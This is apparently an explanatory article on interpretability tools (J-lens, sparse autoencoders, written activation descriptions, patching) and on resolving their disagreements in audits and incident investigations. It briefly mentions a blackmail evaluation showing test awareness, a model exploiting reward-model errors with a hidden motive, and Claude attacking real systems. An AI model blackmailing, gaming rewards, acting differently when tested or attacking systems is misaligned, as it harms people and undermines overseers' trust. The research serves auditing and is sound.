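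Tools may also have examined different layers or positions. On Opus 4.6, the blackmail evaluation had one of the highest J-lens scores for test awareness, yet the written descriptions missed some of the model's own remarks there, probably in part because they covered only a small sample of tokens. Researchers should run both tools on the same activations before treating such a result as a conflict. They should also check which layers each tool covered. The J-lens agent was instructed to trust ideas that appeared across several layers, but its tool returned only one layer.

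Tools with different units can describe the same thing at different levels. In the model that exploited errors in reward models, sparse autoencoders found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The written descriptions sometimes called these habits known biases of reward models. Both could be correct, but only the written descriptions identified the motive that the auditors were looking for.

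If two tools disagree when the claim, layer, position and unit all match, one of them is probably wrong. This may have happened with the Russian transcript. The written descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, but the J-lens surfaced nothing specific to Russian there. The J-lens probably didn't miss it for lack of a word, since "Russian" is so common. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so it didn't need that cue, but this doesn't show when it began to represent Russian. The model that wrote the descriptions may also have guessed, since it started as a copy of the model being studied.

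Patching could help settle this. Researchers could take a similar message that gets an English reply, copy its activations into the first message at the positions before "vodka", and see whether the Russian replies become less common. If they do, something at those positions affects the reply's language, and the lens may have missed it. If nothing changes, the describer's early mentions of Russian look more like guesses, although later cues could be enough to produce the Russian replies on their own.

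### Use in incident investigations

Disagreements like this now come up outside research papers. In Anthropic's statement of priorities from December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team has invested heavily in investigating real incidents, including attacks by Claude on real systems. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. The team is concerned about unwritten reasoning partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

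Other groups have also moved towards practical problems. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's shift to tasks on which researchers can measure whether a method helps.

An incident is a hard case for all these tools because there may be only one transcript, there is no known correct answer to check against, and the model's developer may be the one publishing the explanation. The tool-call and Russian cases suggest that researchers can use a readout to form a hypothesis, then test it with an attribution graph, a changed prompt or a search of the training data. Nanda likewise considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

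Investigators will usually try several tools, which makes it easier to find some that agree. Suppose they run five independent tools with the error rates from the first example and announce a finding whenever at least two flag it. Of 1,000 claims, they would announce about 99 true ones and 236 false ones, so an announced finding would have a 30% chance of being true, slightly lower than for a positive result from one tool. A report on an incident should therefore list every tool the investigators tried, including the ones that found nothing.
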